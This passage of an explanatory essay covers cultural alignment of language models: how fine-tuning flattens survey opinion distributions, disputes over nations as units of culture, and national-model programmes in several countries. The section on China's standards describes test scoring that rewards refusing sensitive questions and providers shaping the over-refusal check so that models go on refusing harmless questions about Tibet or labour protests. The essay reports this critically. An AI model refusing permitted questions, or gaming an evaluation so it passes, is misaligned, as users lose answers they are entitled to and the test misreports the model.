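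Even alignment got worse for some people. For the Nigerian group that the models matched least well, Qwen2.5's alignment score fell from 51.5 to 37.6. Three of the six models improved for this group when trained on data from all 14 countries, but all six got worse when trained without the American and Australian data.

Zhang and colleagues explain the flattening by neural networks' known tendency to settle on simple solutions. They argue that pre-training fixes most of a model's internal structure, so fine-tuning has little room to change it and learns the strongest patterns in the data while dropping the weaker ones. As evidence, they recorded which units in each model were most active on the survey questions before and after fine-tuning. In most cases, less than 10% of the most active units remained in that group afterwards, and fewer units joined the group than left it. This is consistent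 with their explanation but does not establish it, and they do not present it as proof of cause.

The study has other limits. The researchers tested only models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, and only fine-tuning, with English prompts and multiple-choice questions. They also recorded only the most probable answer for each respondent (a temperature of 0). A model that had correctly learned that 70% of a group say yes and 30% say no would therefore answer yes for every member. This may explain some of the flattening in the table.

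### Why matching individuals favours the majority answer

The scoring provides a simpler explanation than the structure of neural networks. Suppose 70% of a country's people answer yes to a question and 30% answer no, and nothing in the prompt tells the model which kind of person it is answering for. If the model says yes with probability q, the chance that it matches a randomly chosen respondent is:

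0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The score rises with q, the probability that the model says yes. A model that answers in proportion (q = 0.7) scores 0.58, and one that always says yes (q = 1) scores 0.70. Anyone who selects or trains models by this score will push them toward always saying yes, and the view of the 30% who say no will disappear from the answers. The same holds with more than two options.

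The prompt could in principle identify the people who say no, but demographic details rarely do. Hu and Collier, cited by Czolgowski and Iyasele, found that characteristics such as age, sex and education accounted for less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks.

A measure that compares whole distributions removes the incentive. By Jensen-Shannon similarity, a model that always answers yes scores 0.59 for this country, while one that answers yes as often as the country's people do scores a perfect 1.

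Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested models on 10,000 answers that people in twelve countries gave to six World Values Survey questions. The most accurate model, a version of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 that Ziaei trained on other survey questions, matched 57.9% of the answers. Always giving each country's most common answer would match 63.2%, even though this rule allows no variety within a country.

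Ziaei also measured the spread of each model's answers by dividing their standard deviation by that of people's answers, so that 1 means the same spread. Training on the survey raised Tulu's accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9% but cut its spread from 0.64 to 0.50. The spread was between 0.70 and 0.87 for five Western countries, 0.16 for Ethiopia and 0.11 for Nigeria. Taking only the model's most probable answer does not explain the narrow spread, because sampling answers from its probabilities (at a temperature of 1) changed only 3.7% of them and left the spread at 0.51.

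Much of the loss occurs before anyone adapts a model to a country. Llama 3.1, the base model for Tulu, had a spread of 1.22, which was wider than the spread among people and the same for Western and other countries. The first stage of ordinary post-training reduced the spread to 0.59 and created the gap between Western and other countries.

Methods differ in how strongly they reward a match. Ordinary fine-tuning on individual answers does not, in theory, favour the majority, because it maximises the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each person's answer:

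0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q)

This is highest at q = 0.7. In Ziaei's tests on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuning reduced the spread by only 0.05, and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers reduced it by 0.11. The spread fell most, from 0.73 to 0.21, with a reward that Ziaei had designed to teach the distribution. The reward for each answer was the share of people who had given that answer. Under this rule, always saying yes scores 0.70 and answering in proportion scores 0.58, as before. A reward for exact matches should have had a similar effect, but the model barely learned from it.

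Losing variety does not always make the overall match worse. Training on the survey reduced the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of Tulu's answers and people's from 0.69 to 0.55, because it moved the centre of Tulu's answers closer to the centre of people's. The base model was slightly closer still, at 0.52.

How much the loss matters also depends on what the model is used for. When Ziaei asked the trained Tulu whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, it answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, although the Kenyan average was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Those answers describe Kenyan opinion poorly, but few people would want a model to express the average Kenyan view when giving its own advice.

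### Training on distributions

Developers can also train a model on the shares themselves. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, gave a Llama model of 1 billion parameters American opinion questions along with the percentage of people who had chosen each option. The training minimised the cross-entropy, which for the shares P and the model's probabilities Q is:

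−Σᵢ Pᵢ log Qᵢ

For the 70/30 country, this is the fine-tuning formula above with the sign reversed, so the minimum is again at q = 0.7. Statisticians call such a measure a proper scoring rule because a model gets the best score only by giving the true probabilities. In practice, the difference is that each example now shows the model the whole split, while a single respondent's answer shows only one side.

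On questions that Jo kept out of training, the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and public opinion fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Training on one topic improved results on nearly all the others, and training on politics particularly helped with questions about trust in institutions. But the model did worse on a general-knowledge test. In a separate experiment, Jo trained it on the spread of answers from a television quiz show, and it then told jokes without punchlines and left about a third of its stories unfinished. The model is tiny and the data is American, so the study doesn't show that the method would preserve differences between countries.

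*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) describes a similar first step that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with a separate target distribution for each demographic group. *CuMA* (2026) gives the model several sets of added connections and chooses among them by the user's demographic profile, so that groups with conflicting values do not pull the same connections in opposite directions. It reports accuracy more than 5% above that of comparable methods, and a distance of 0.19 from people's distributions. The method requires the user's demographic profile, which is often missing or private.

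Restoring variety after training has worked less well. Ziaei sent 5% of questions to a different model that had not trained on the survey, which raised the spread from 0.51 to 0.62 overall and from 0.13 to only 0.36 for Nigeria. Accuracy fell by about a point, as the 70/30 arithmetic predicts when added variety carries no new information about the respondent.

Matching a distribution may suit a researcher who wants to simulate a survey better than a person who wants advice. If 70% of Georgians think a daughter should take her father in, a daughter who asks a model that matches them will have a 70% chance of reading that she should and a 30% chance of reading that she need not. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) distinguishes matching a distribution from reflecting the views of a chosen group and from presenting the range of possible answers. Only a model that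 presents the range would let every daughter know that Georgians disagree.

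## Is the country the right unit of value?

Every method of aligning a model with Georgian values assumes that Georgians have some values in common. How far that is true depends on whether disagreements about values are mainly between countries or mainly within them. Survey researchers can measure both, but they have argued for decades about what the results mean.

### Splitting the differences between people

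Suppose researchers score people in many countries on how much they value obedience. The variance of the scores, which is their average squared distance from the overall mean, splits into two parts. One reflects how far each country's mean lies from the overall mean, and the other how far individuals lie from the mean of their own country:

σ²(total) = σ²(between) + σ²(within)

share between countries = σ²(between) / σ²(total)

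The share of variance in a score that lies between countries can range from 0%, where every country has the same mean and knowing where someone lives doesn't help predict her score, to 100%, where everyone in a country has the same score.

Take a share of 10%, which is close to common estimates for personal values. If the total variance is 1, the standard deviation between countries is √0.1 = 0.32 and the standard deviation within them is √0.9 = 0.95. Two countries whose means lie one between-country standard deviation apart, a fairly ordinary gap, then differ by d = 0.32 / 0.95 = 0.33 within-country standard deviations. If the scores in each country follow a bell curve, the two curves overlap by:

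overlap = 2Φ(−d/2) = 2Φ(−0.167) ≈ 0.87

Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The two populations' distributions of opinion overlap by about 87%. If someone picks one person at random from each country, the person from the higher-scoring country has the higher score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even countries at opposite extremes, four between-country standard deviations apart, overlap by about half.

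The share of variance in people's answers that nationality accounts for differs greatly from question to question. In the survey figures, 93% of Georgians and 16% of Dutch people agreed that adult children owe their parents long-term care. Counting the two countries equally, nationality accounts for about 60% of the variance on that question. These two countries are unusually far apart, and the share across all countries would be much smaller, but on questions like this a person's country is a good clue to their answer.

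### The dispute over national culture

Hofstede built his scales from surveys of one company's employees in its subsidiaries around the world. He calculated that a person's country accounted for 4.2% of the variance in the answers, and Gerhart and Fang later estimated 1% to 7% from the same data. Both figures appear in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016), a statistical summary of later research on his scales.

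In *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013), McSweeney objects to using national scores to explain how individuals, companies and groups of consumers behave. This is the ecological fallacy, which means inferring something about a group's members from the group's average. In the example above, someone who guessed this way which of two people scores higher would be wrong 41% of the time. Hofstede agreed that his scores describe nations and not individuals. In an earlier reply to McSweeney, Hofstede (2002) also conceded that nations are not the best units for studying culture, but called them "usually the only kind of units available".

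In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, the psychologists Fischer and Schwartz (2011) analysed three surveys, each with a different measure of values: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey samples from 62 countries. In all three, people in different countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter most. Country accounted for a little over 10% of the variance on average. Nearly everyone ranked values linked to autonomy, close relationships and competence highly. Only conformity values fit the idea of a shared national culture, with people in a country agreeing among themselves and differing from people elsewhere. Fischer and Schwartz also ruled out two ways the survey method could have produced this result: people judging themselves against their neighbours, and populations using answer scales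 differently.

Taras and colleagues combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's scales or similar ones. Differences between countries accounted for 16% to 21% of the variance in values. Occupation, sorted into only seven categories, accounted for about half of the variance in power distance. When they statistically divided the samples into groups with similar values, the best division had between four and eight groups, far fewer than the number of countries. For individualism there were four groups, which differed mainly in personal and national wealth. They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a builder a few blocks away.

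This evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of studies. The data covered only 32 countries and regions and treated all the Arab countries as one and most of Africa as another, so a difference between Egypt and Jordan counted as variation within a country. Each data point was also an average for a whole sample, so differences in how two research teams worked in the same country counted as variation within it too. And some of the characteristics that did better than country in the tests, such as corruption and economic freedom, are themselves measurements of whole countries. Those results are a reason to group similar countries together, but they don't show that nationality is unimportant.

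Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On "Nationology"*, defend the nation as the unit for studying culture. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so differences between individuals are the wrong thing to study, and that much of this variation is noise, such as careless answers or passing moods, which averaging removes. When they averaged World Values Survey answers by town and region, nations accounted for most of the remaining variation. Ethnic, linguistic and religious groups and social categories added almost nothing to what nations already explained. They compare national culture to a gravitational field that keeps individuals and subcultures in orbit around a common centre.

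Both sets of findings can be true, because averaging changes the calculation. For averages of n people drawn at random from each country, the share becomes:

share(n) = σ²(between) / ( σ²(between) + σ²(within)/n )

If differences between countries account for 10% of the variance among individuals, they account for 92% of the variance among averages of 100 people per country, although nobody's answer has changed. Some of the variation that averaging removes is noise, and the rest is real disagreement. Even if noise made up 30% of all the variance, removing it would raise the country share among individuals only from 10% to 14%.

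Akaliyski and colleagues found that towns in the same country differ from one another less than countries do, which the arithmetic doesn't guarantee. This suggests that most people who disagree with their country's majority live in the same places as the majority. A national average therefore describes a country well, but it is a poor way to guess the views of the individual citizens a model advises.

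### Whose answers do the models match?

These studies compared people with one another. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) instead examined what predicts how closely a person's answers match a model's. They used the answers of all 50,116 respondents to the 2023–24 European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel. They chose this survey partly because models have probably seen the World Values Survey's questions and results in training.

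They put the survey's 47 questions on values and opinions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, counting Mistral Medium 3.5 twice because they ran it at two reasoning settings. Each model answered each question 20 times in English, without being told to represent any country, and its most frequent answer counted. For each question, a person's match with a model is:

match = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / length of the scale

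A person's overall score is the average over the 45 question wordings that every model answered. The average respondent's score ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 and Mistral Medium to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7.

The models matched some groups better than others. The table shows the gap in average score between pairs of groups, averaged over the ten models.

| Groups compared | Gap in match |
|---|---|
| Swedes (highest country) and Bulgarians (lowest) | 0.090 |
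| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

Muslims' answers matched the models' least closely of any social group, scoring 0.035 below the average. On a scale from 0 to 10, that is about a third of a point further from the models' answers on a typical question. People who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority scored 0.01 below average. People with a non-Western immigrant background also scored below average, while those with a Western one scored above it, though the difference was small. Scores rose with income, education and job status, and were lower among people who had grown up in financial difficulty. Unemployed people also tended to score low.

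Wightman and colleagues suggest that traditional views may explain religious people's low scores. Several questions concerned gender equality or the rights of gay people, and most models either supported equal rights or declined to answer. If they are right, the gap for Muslims may come mainly from a few topics, but they did not test this separately. The gap is also a small difference between averages, so it is weak evidence about any one person.

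The gaps between countries might only reflect differences in the makeup of their populations. If Bulgaria has more poor people than Sweden and the models match poor people badly, Bulgaria will score lower for that reason alone. To test this, Wightman and colleagues gave more weight to respondents who were unusual for their country, so that every country had roughly the same mix of incomes, ages, religions and other characteristics. The spread between countries barely changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores differed most between countries, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294. The reweighting balanced religion less well than the other characteristics, so religion may still explain some of the gap.

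They then measured how well country and social characteristics predicted individuals' scores. Country alone explained 27.8% of the variance for Claude Opus 4.6, 7.3% for Mistral Large, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. For every model, country explained at least about as much as 15 social characteristics combined, including age, sex, income, education, religion and occupation. Country and social characteristics together explained considerably more than either alone, from 27.8% of the variance for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. More flexible statistical models, which could have picked up patterns specific to a country or a combination of characteristics, did only a little better. Poorer or more religious people therefore seem to be further from the language models in much the same way across Europe.

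These percentages describe variance in how well people match a model, not variance in their values. Suppose a model answers 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, everyone in one country answers 1, and everyone in another answers 5. Country then explains all the variance in values but none of the variance in match, because everyone is two steps from the model. Mistral Large often gave middle answers, which may be why country explained so little of the variance in its scores. Averaging over 45 wordings also cancels some of the noise in single answers, which can raise the share that country explains. The 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore can't be compared with Fischer and Schwartz's 10%.

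The result also depended on which questions counted as measuring values. Twenty-one of them come from a questionnaire on basic personal values, which asks respondents how much they resemble an imaginary person, such as one who wants to be rich or follows family customs. On these questions, country alone explained much less for the models from OpenAI and DeepSeek and for Mistral Medium, and less than social characteristics did. Claude Opus 4.6 was the clear exception. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the wider set of questions, which covers topics such as climate change and trust, partly captures a country's political climate and media. A developer who tunes a model to a country's survey answers may therefore be copying its current politics more than its lasting values. But the models' answers to the personal questions may not mean much, because it is strange to ask a language model how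 much it resembles an imaginary person.

A general weakness of survey tests is that a model's answers can change with the wording, and this study used only one. Resampling DeepSeek V4's 20 answers also changed its most frequent answer on 23 of the 45 wordings. This changed the scores, but the gaps between groups stayed much the same, so the gaps are the more reliable finding.

The models were not told to represent a country, so the study shows whose values they reflect by default. Adapting a model to Bulgaria would probably bring it closer to the average Bulgarian, but not necessarily to Bulgaria's Muslims. Their distance from the adapted model would depend on how much their values differ from those of other Bulgarians.

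### Culture as something people do

Surveys treat a value as something a person has and a questionnaire can record. Anthropologists tend to reject this, and their objection applies to any fixed grouping of people. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, argue that people continually enact culture in their daily interactions, so nationality, religion or ethnicity cannot stand in for it. They call culture "fractal", meaning that it is as complicated in a village as in a country, and that collecting more data will never capture it completely.

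They borrow an example that the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous. A twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid, but only the wink means something, and only somebody who knows the situation can tell them apart. Likewise, one Georgian daughter takes in her ailing father because she thinks she owes it to him, another because there is no decent care home nearby, and a third because her brothers expect it. A survey of living arrangements would count all three as the same.

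*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) adds that values change as people live together, so a model trained on old records learns what people said under conditions that may no longer exist. There is some survey evidence for this. Taras and colleagues found that acceptance of unequal power and discomfort with uncertainty have both fallen steadily around the world. The World Values Survey round that most alignment research uses ran from 2017 to 2022, partly during the Covid-19 pandemic. A model tuned to it will keep giving those answers as opinion changes, and its answers will conflict with the views of people who are changing their country's norms.

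Schmer-Galunder also warns against turning values into targets at all, and compares the practice to eighteenth-century German forestry. Foresters planted timber trees in regular rows and cleared everything else. Timber yields rose for generations, but then the forests began to die because they had lost the undergrowth that kept the soil and wildlife healthy. This is only an analogy, but the flattening that Zhang and colleagues and Ziaei measured is a similar kind of loss.

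Neither paper reports an experiment, and their alternative would be hard to carry out at scale. Orlowski and colleagues hold that alignment is a property of a single exchange, not of a model, since the same answer can suit one user and offend another. They want developers to choose a narrow setting, define what a good answer would be there, and have people from that setting judge the results. A hospital in Tbilisi could do this, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could not do it for all of them. Its model could still ask the daughter what she and her family think before advising her.

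Schmer-Galunder acknowledges that anthropology developed many of its most influential concepts in the service of colonial administration, by sorting peoples into categories that outsiders could use. Some of today's national borders have a similar origin.

### Where borders fit badly

Britain created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience. Taras and colleagues use it as an example of a country where the history and traditions of particular peoples often matter more than national institutions. Borders drawn in this way can also divide a people, leaving nearly identical cultures on both sides. Telling a model to answer as a Nigerian amounts to asking for an average of groups that may have little in common, and the result may represent none of them.

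Other peoples live in several states and are a minority in each. The Kurdish homeland, for example, is divided among Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Models tuned to each country's average would give Kurds four sets of answers, none drawn mainly from Kurdish opinion. Whether such a people has a right to its own model is a question about self-determination, but whatever the answer, national averages don't measure its opinion separately.

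Some countries contain several long-established cultures, so researchers have calculated separate scores for German-, French- and Italian-speaking Switzerland and for English- and French-speaking Canada. Taras and colleagues think this leaves the same problem within each region, since people there differ too. They add that values may vary between mailroom staff and executives in the same building.

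Emigrants raise a different problem, because "her country" can mean several things. Suppose the Georgian daughter lives in Amsterdam, writes in English and has a father in Tbilisi. A model that went by her location would give her the Dutch view of what she owes him, one that went by her citizenship would give her the Georgian view, and one that went by her language might give her neither. Her father's location matters in any case, because the services available to him depend on it. Her values may come from either place or both. Surveys such as the European Social Survey include people in the country where they live, so her opinion would count slightly toward the Dutch average and not at all toward the Georgian one.

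### The practical reply

People who defend using the country as the unit of value usually argue, as Hofstede did, that nothing better is available. Taras and colleagues partly agree. Schools, courts, media and welfare systems shape what people think, and they mostly stop at national borders. Governments also collect statistics by country. A company generally knows roughly where a user is, but not her income, religion or occupation, and many people would object if it asked. Governments pay for national models and have no reason to pay for one that represents lawyers everywhere.

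Predicting values from income or religion instead of nationality also has problems. In Quartz's *Why you shouldn’t identify your colleagues with their home country*, Taras said he could predict a person's values fairly accurately from her income but would probably get them wrong from her nationality. His own study doesn't support that much confidence, because no single characteristic in it accounted for more than half of the variance. A model that guessed from income would often be wrong too, and one that assumed a Muslim user held conservative views would be stereotyping her based on a small average difference.

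The practical reply justifies some uses of the country better than others. It is a good reason to adapt a model to local services and to national law, which applies to everyone who lives there. It also justifies measuring opinion by country, as long as the results include the spread of answers. It is a much weaker reason for a model to voice the country's average opinion as its own, because the case for doing so rests on the average being easy to obtain. A model that assumed every Georgian accepted the duty of long-term care for a parent would be wrong about 7% of them. Compatriots disagree far more on most other questions, so the same assumption would be wrong much more often.

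The reply also treats the country as a single party. The survey data records what residents think, but the money for a national model comes from a government, which may want something else.

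## What do governments ask of national language models?

Governments want three things from national models. Some want a model that writes the national language well and knows the country. Some want one that no foreign supplier can withdraw or change. A few, most clearly China and Russia, require models to conform to values that the state has written down. Official statements often combine these aims, although a government can seek better language skills and more independence without deciding what people should believe. In February 2026, delegates from over 100 countries met in Bangkok and adopted a declaration on AI sovereignty. According to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia’s AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*, a commentary from Singapore, the declaration presents owning models as necessary for them to reflect a nation's "languages, cultures, and values".

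### Language and local knowledge

Portugal's Amália has the narrowest aim, which is to work well in European Portuguese. Jungco (2026), in *Portugal Launches ‘Amália,’ an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese*, reported in July that it was the country's first open-source model for that variety. Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal, so general models probably learn Portuguese mostly from Brazilian text and may answer a student in Lisbon in Brazilian Portuguese. Native speakers can check whether Amália does better even if they disagree about moral questions such as abortion.

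Singapore launched SEA-LION in December 2023, after its government identified a "strategic need to develop sovereign capabilities in LLMs". Its developers take an existing open model, train it further on text in 13 Southeast Asian languages, and fine-tune it for the region. Fulcrum reports that it does well against the major models on tests of those languages. The developers release the model for others to use, and Indonesia's Sahabat-AI builds on it.

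SEA-LION serves a region, so it is not strictly a national model. Latam-GPT is even less national, because 60 institutions in 15 Latin American countries are developing it together. Joint development works well for language because Spanish-speaking countries can share text, and small countries can't easily pay for a model alone. It would work much less well if governments required the model to follow set values, since all 15 would first have to agree on one list.

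Qatar's effort is harder to classify. Gulf Times' *AI and cultural identity* (2026) describes plans for models that work in Arabic and reflect the nation's cultural identity. The Qatar Foundation, an education and research body, has signed a memorandum with the American company Scale AI to train Qatari students and study the ethics of AI and its connections with Arabic language and culture. One of the main obstacles is a shortage of Arabic training data, which engineers can work on. It is less clear what reflecting cultural identity would require. A model might do so by knowing how Qataris receive guests or by taking conservative positions on family and religion, and the officials in the article don't say which they want.

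### Independence from foreign suppliers

In late December 2025, a new feature of xAI's model Grok let users generate sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned Grok, and lifted the bans only when xAI restricted the feature. Fulcrum treats the episode as an example of the risk of depending on foreign models. The three governments got the restriction they wanted, but only by blocking the whole product, and a smaller country acting alone might have had less leverage.

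A country that wants its own model can adapt an open foreign one, as Singapore does, or build one from scratch, as Malaysia has done with ILMU, which the conglomerate YTL developed with Universiti Malaya. Building from scratch costs considerably more, but it protects the country if the makers of open models change their terms. It doesn't remove all dependence on foreign companies, because ILMU's developers partner with the American chip company Nvidia.

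Whether developers adapt an existing model or build one from scratch also affects its values. An adapted model starts with the leanings its first developers gave it, while a model built from scratch gets its leanings from the texts its developers gather. ILMU's team collects licensed, Malaysia-centred material, including educational and government texts, and keeps it on servers in Malaysia. Such texts are a sensible source of local facts, but they also tend to present a country's history and institutions as its government sees them, so a model could pick up an official outlook without any rule requiring it.

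According to Fulcrum, the main risk is that national models may not attract enough users to justify their cost, because ChatGPT and its rivals started earlier and dominate the market. Governments can supply users by adopting the models in public services. Sahabat-AI's developers, for example, are working with the Indonesian government on a platform for public services. People who dislike the model's answers could then avoid it in their private lives but still encounter it when they deal with the state.

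### How China turns "core socialist values" into a test

In 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued its Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which require providers to "uphold core socialist values". The Communist Party lists twelve: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. An engineer can't test a model against "harmony" without a more specific definition, but the Measures also contain more concrete bans on content that endangers national security, subverts state power or undermines national unity.

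Two technical standards supply the numbers: TC260-003, from February 2024, and its successor GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from a Slovak institute for Asian studies, describes how they work. They treat violations of core socialist values as one of several main safety risks, alongside discrimination, commercial and intellectual-property violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers. Before launching a service to the public, a provider must:

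1. submit at least 2,000 test questions that cover these risks;
2. show that the model responds acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by answering within limits the state approves;
3. show that it wrongly refuses no more than 5% of harmless questions;
4. keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords;
5. register the service with the Cyberspace Administration.

By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the registration.

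The scoring favours refusing sensitive questions, because a refusal always passes, while an answer passes only if it stays within the limits. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 questions are sensitive, the model passes all the others, and 70% of its answers to the sensitive ones are acceptable. It fails 300 questions, scores 85% and can't launch. If it instead refuses half of the sensitive questions, it fails only 150, scores 92.5% and can launch, even though its answers are no better.

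The 5% ceiling should discourage this, but the questions used to measure wrongful refusals are not public, and CEIAS thinks the companies most likely write them. A provider could therefore leave out harmless questions about Tibet or labour protests, and its model could go on refusing them. The test does not reward models for defending freedom or democracy, although both are on the Party's list. The effects also reach beyond China, since some Chinese models recited official positions when CEIAS asked them about politics in other countries.

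### Russia's two statuses

Russia's Law No. 243-FZ, which Vladimir Putin signed on 26 July 2026, is mainly about state support. According to Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, a draft published in March tried to cover the whole field of AI, including the rights of individuals and the duties of companies that deploy it. Lawyers, businesses and even organisations close to the government criticised the draft as badly written. The bill that replaced it in June covered only large foundation models, which the law defines as general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters.

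The law creates two statuses for models, sovereign and national. For a model to be sovereign, a Russian legal entity must develop it entirely and control it throughout its life. A national model also needs a Russian developer but may incorporate open foreign models and components. Both kinds must generate and store their answers in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and an assessor must find that the models conform to Russian law and to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

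Few existing models look like candidates for sovereign status. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and that T-Bank and the telecoms company MTS also build on Qwen. The state-controlled bank Sber trains its GigaChat from scratch, but its engineers say they modelled the architecture on that of China's DeepSeek.

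Building a Russian model on Qwen, which a Chinese company made under Chinese rules, fits poorly with Putin's reason for the policy. *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026), an article in the business daily Kommersant, reports a speech on 26 November in which Putin argued that models trained on foreign values would suggest those values to millions of people, and that the sovereignty of "our thinking" was at stake. The ministry's draft rules partly address this by requiring the developer of a national model to control its essential characteristics and to be free to retrain it, even if that changes how the model works.

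No developer has to seek either status. In August, *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026), a report by the Russian business radio station BFM, described the planned tests as voluntary and said that passing would open the way to state support and public procurement. But the government may also require state information systems and other sensitive sectors to use only sovereign and national models, according to Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026). If it does, a company that wants those customers would have to qualify. In China, a provider must pass testing before it can offer a service to the public.

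### Who would test Russian models, and when

The law left the procedure to the government, and the plan has changed. In August the Ministry of Digital Development was drafting rules with the FSB, Russia's security service, and the FSTEC, its technical-security agency. Under those rules, accredited laboratories would have tested a model's answers and tried to get around its safeguards, and the ministry would have decided. Under the draft by-laws that the ministry published on 27 November, one institute would do the testing and a commission would decide.

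Коммерсантъ's *Минцифры предложило открыть ИИ доступ к госданным для обучения* (2026) reports that Russia's digital ministry proposed giving AI access to state data for training. *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026), by the independent broadcaster TV Rain (Дождь), reports that the ministry has developed rules for checking whether AI models in Russia conform to traditional values.

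1. The developer discloses the model's architecture and number of parameters, confirms that its servers are in Russia, and gives the testers unlimited access to its programming interface.
2. The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, tests the model's answers against Russian law and traditional values, at the federal budget's expense.
3. The ministry checks the information in the application.
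4. The security agencies decide whether to approve it.
5. A commission on digital development takes the final decision, and approved models go into a public register.

Most of the law took effect on 1 September 2026. The provisions on the two statuses follow on 1 March 2027, when the ministry also wants its by-laws to take effect. Existing systems are exempt until 1 September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia. On 30 November the rules for the values test were still a draft, so the government had not yet adopted the decree that the whole assessment depends on.

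### From a list of values to a trained model

Russia's list of traditional values comes from President Putin's decree No. 809 of November 2022. It includes life, dignity, human rights and freedoms, patriotism, service to the Fatherland, a strong family, the priority of the spiritual over the material, collectivism, and historical memory. China's list comes from the Communist Party. Neither list comes from a survey or records how many people hold each value, so neither gives a distribution of the population's answers for a model to match.

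A model could therefore match Russian opinion and still do badly on a Russian values test. In the survey data that Durmus and colleagues used, more Russians accepted sex between unmarried adults than rejected it. The decree doesn't mention the subject, but an examiner could easily decide that the more common answer conflicts with "a strong family".

Someone then has to turn the list into test questions with correct answers. Kuteynikov and Popovets report a plan to work with the industry to build a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, from the presidential list. Under the November draft, the institute scores answers using test tasks and "reference data". Most of the moral decisions would be made at this stage. Suppose the daughter with the ailing father lives in Kazan. "A strong family" suggests that she should take him in. "Dignity" might favour professional care if she can't look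 after him properly, and "human rights and freedoms" might leave the choice to her. The list includes all three values but doesn't rank them, so whoever writes the reference answer decides which takes priority in her case.

The companies involved in this would also be the ones tested. Sber, T-Bank, Yandex and MTS lead Russian model development, and all four depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill, according to Kuteynikov and Popovets. In China, by contrast, the state sets the risk categories and pass marks, and each provider compiles its own questions. A cautious provider there has a strong incentive to set stricter limits than the regulator would, because limits that are too loose could prevent its launch.

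A benchmark can also take its answers from public opinion. For *KorNAT* (2024), Lee, Kim and colleagues surveyed 6,174 South Koreans to get reference answers for about 4,000 questions on social values, and added some 6,000 questions on common knowledge from sources such as school textbooks. A government-affiliated body checked the quality of the dataset, but the answers on social values came from the survey, which makes the benchmark easier to defend as a record of Korean opinion. Using a survey doesn't by itself protect minorities, because a developer can still train a model to give the most common answer. But a survey records how many people disagree, and an outsider can repeat it.

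The Russian draft would also use AI models as graders. The AI grader that Zhao and colleagues used disagreed with them about one time in five. The Russian graders might disagree with human examiners about as often, even if the examiners agreed among themselves about what "mercy" or "collectivism" requires.

A developer whose model needs to pass will train it to do so, most simply by rewarding answers that match the reference. Rewarding a model for matching individual people makes its answers less varied as a side effect, but reference answers do this deliberately, because every other answer counts as an error, however many people hold it. The state can also shape the training texts. The ministry explained in ПРАЙМ's news agency report *Минцифры разработало документы о регулировании ИИ-моделей в России* (2026) that the draft rules would give developers of sovereign and national models access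 to state data, except personal data and legally protected secrets, and let them ask for material that the state's catalogues don't yet hold.

The people who use these models have very little say at any of these steps. The Russian ministry has opened its draft to public discussion, but people can comment only on the procedure, not on the decree behind it. The draft also provides for updating and publishing the test tasks, at most once a year. Publication would be the most useful safeguard, because lawyers, priests and journalists could see what the state counts as a traditional answer and dispute it. It would also let developers train on the questions, so a pass might show only that a model had learned the test. The Chinese question sets and keyword lists are not public.

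Neither Коммерсантъ nor Дождь mentions a way to appeal a failed test. A rejected company could presumably go to court, as it could over other official decisions, but a user who believes the reference answers misrepresent what Russians value has received no decision that she could challenge. China's Interim Measures let users complain about services that break the rules. A user can therefore report a chatbot for undermining national unity, but she has no obvious ground for complaint if it refuses to discuss her views.

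### Do national models fit their users better?

Governments usually justify national models by claiming that such models serve the country's people better. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae et al., 2025) tests this claim with a new dataset and a method for examining how safe the models are and how well they suit their users' social and cultural background. It finds that the models help support languages with little training data but do not always serve their target users well.

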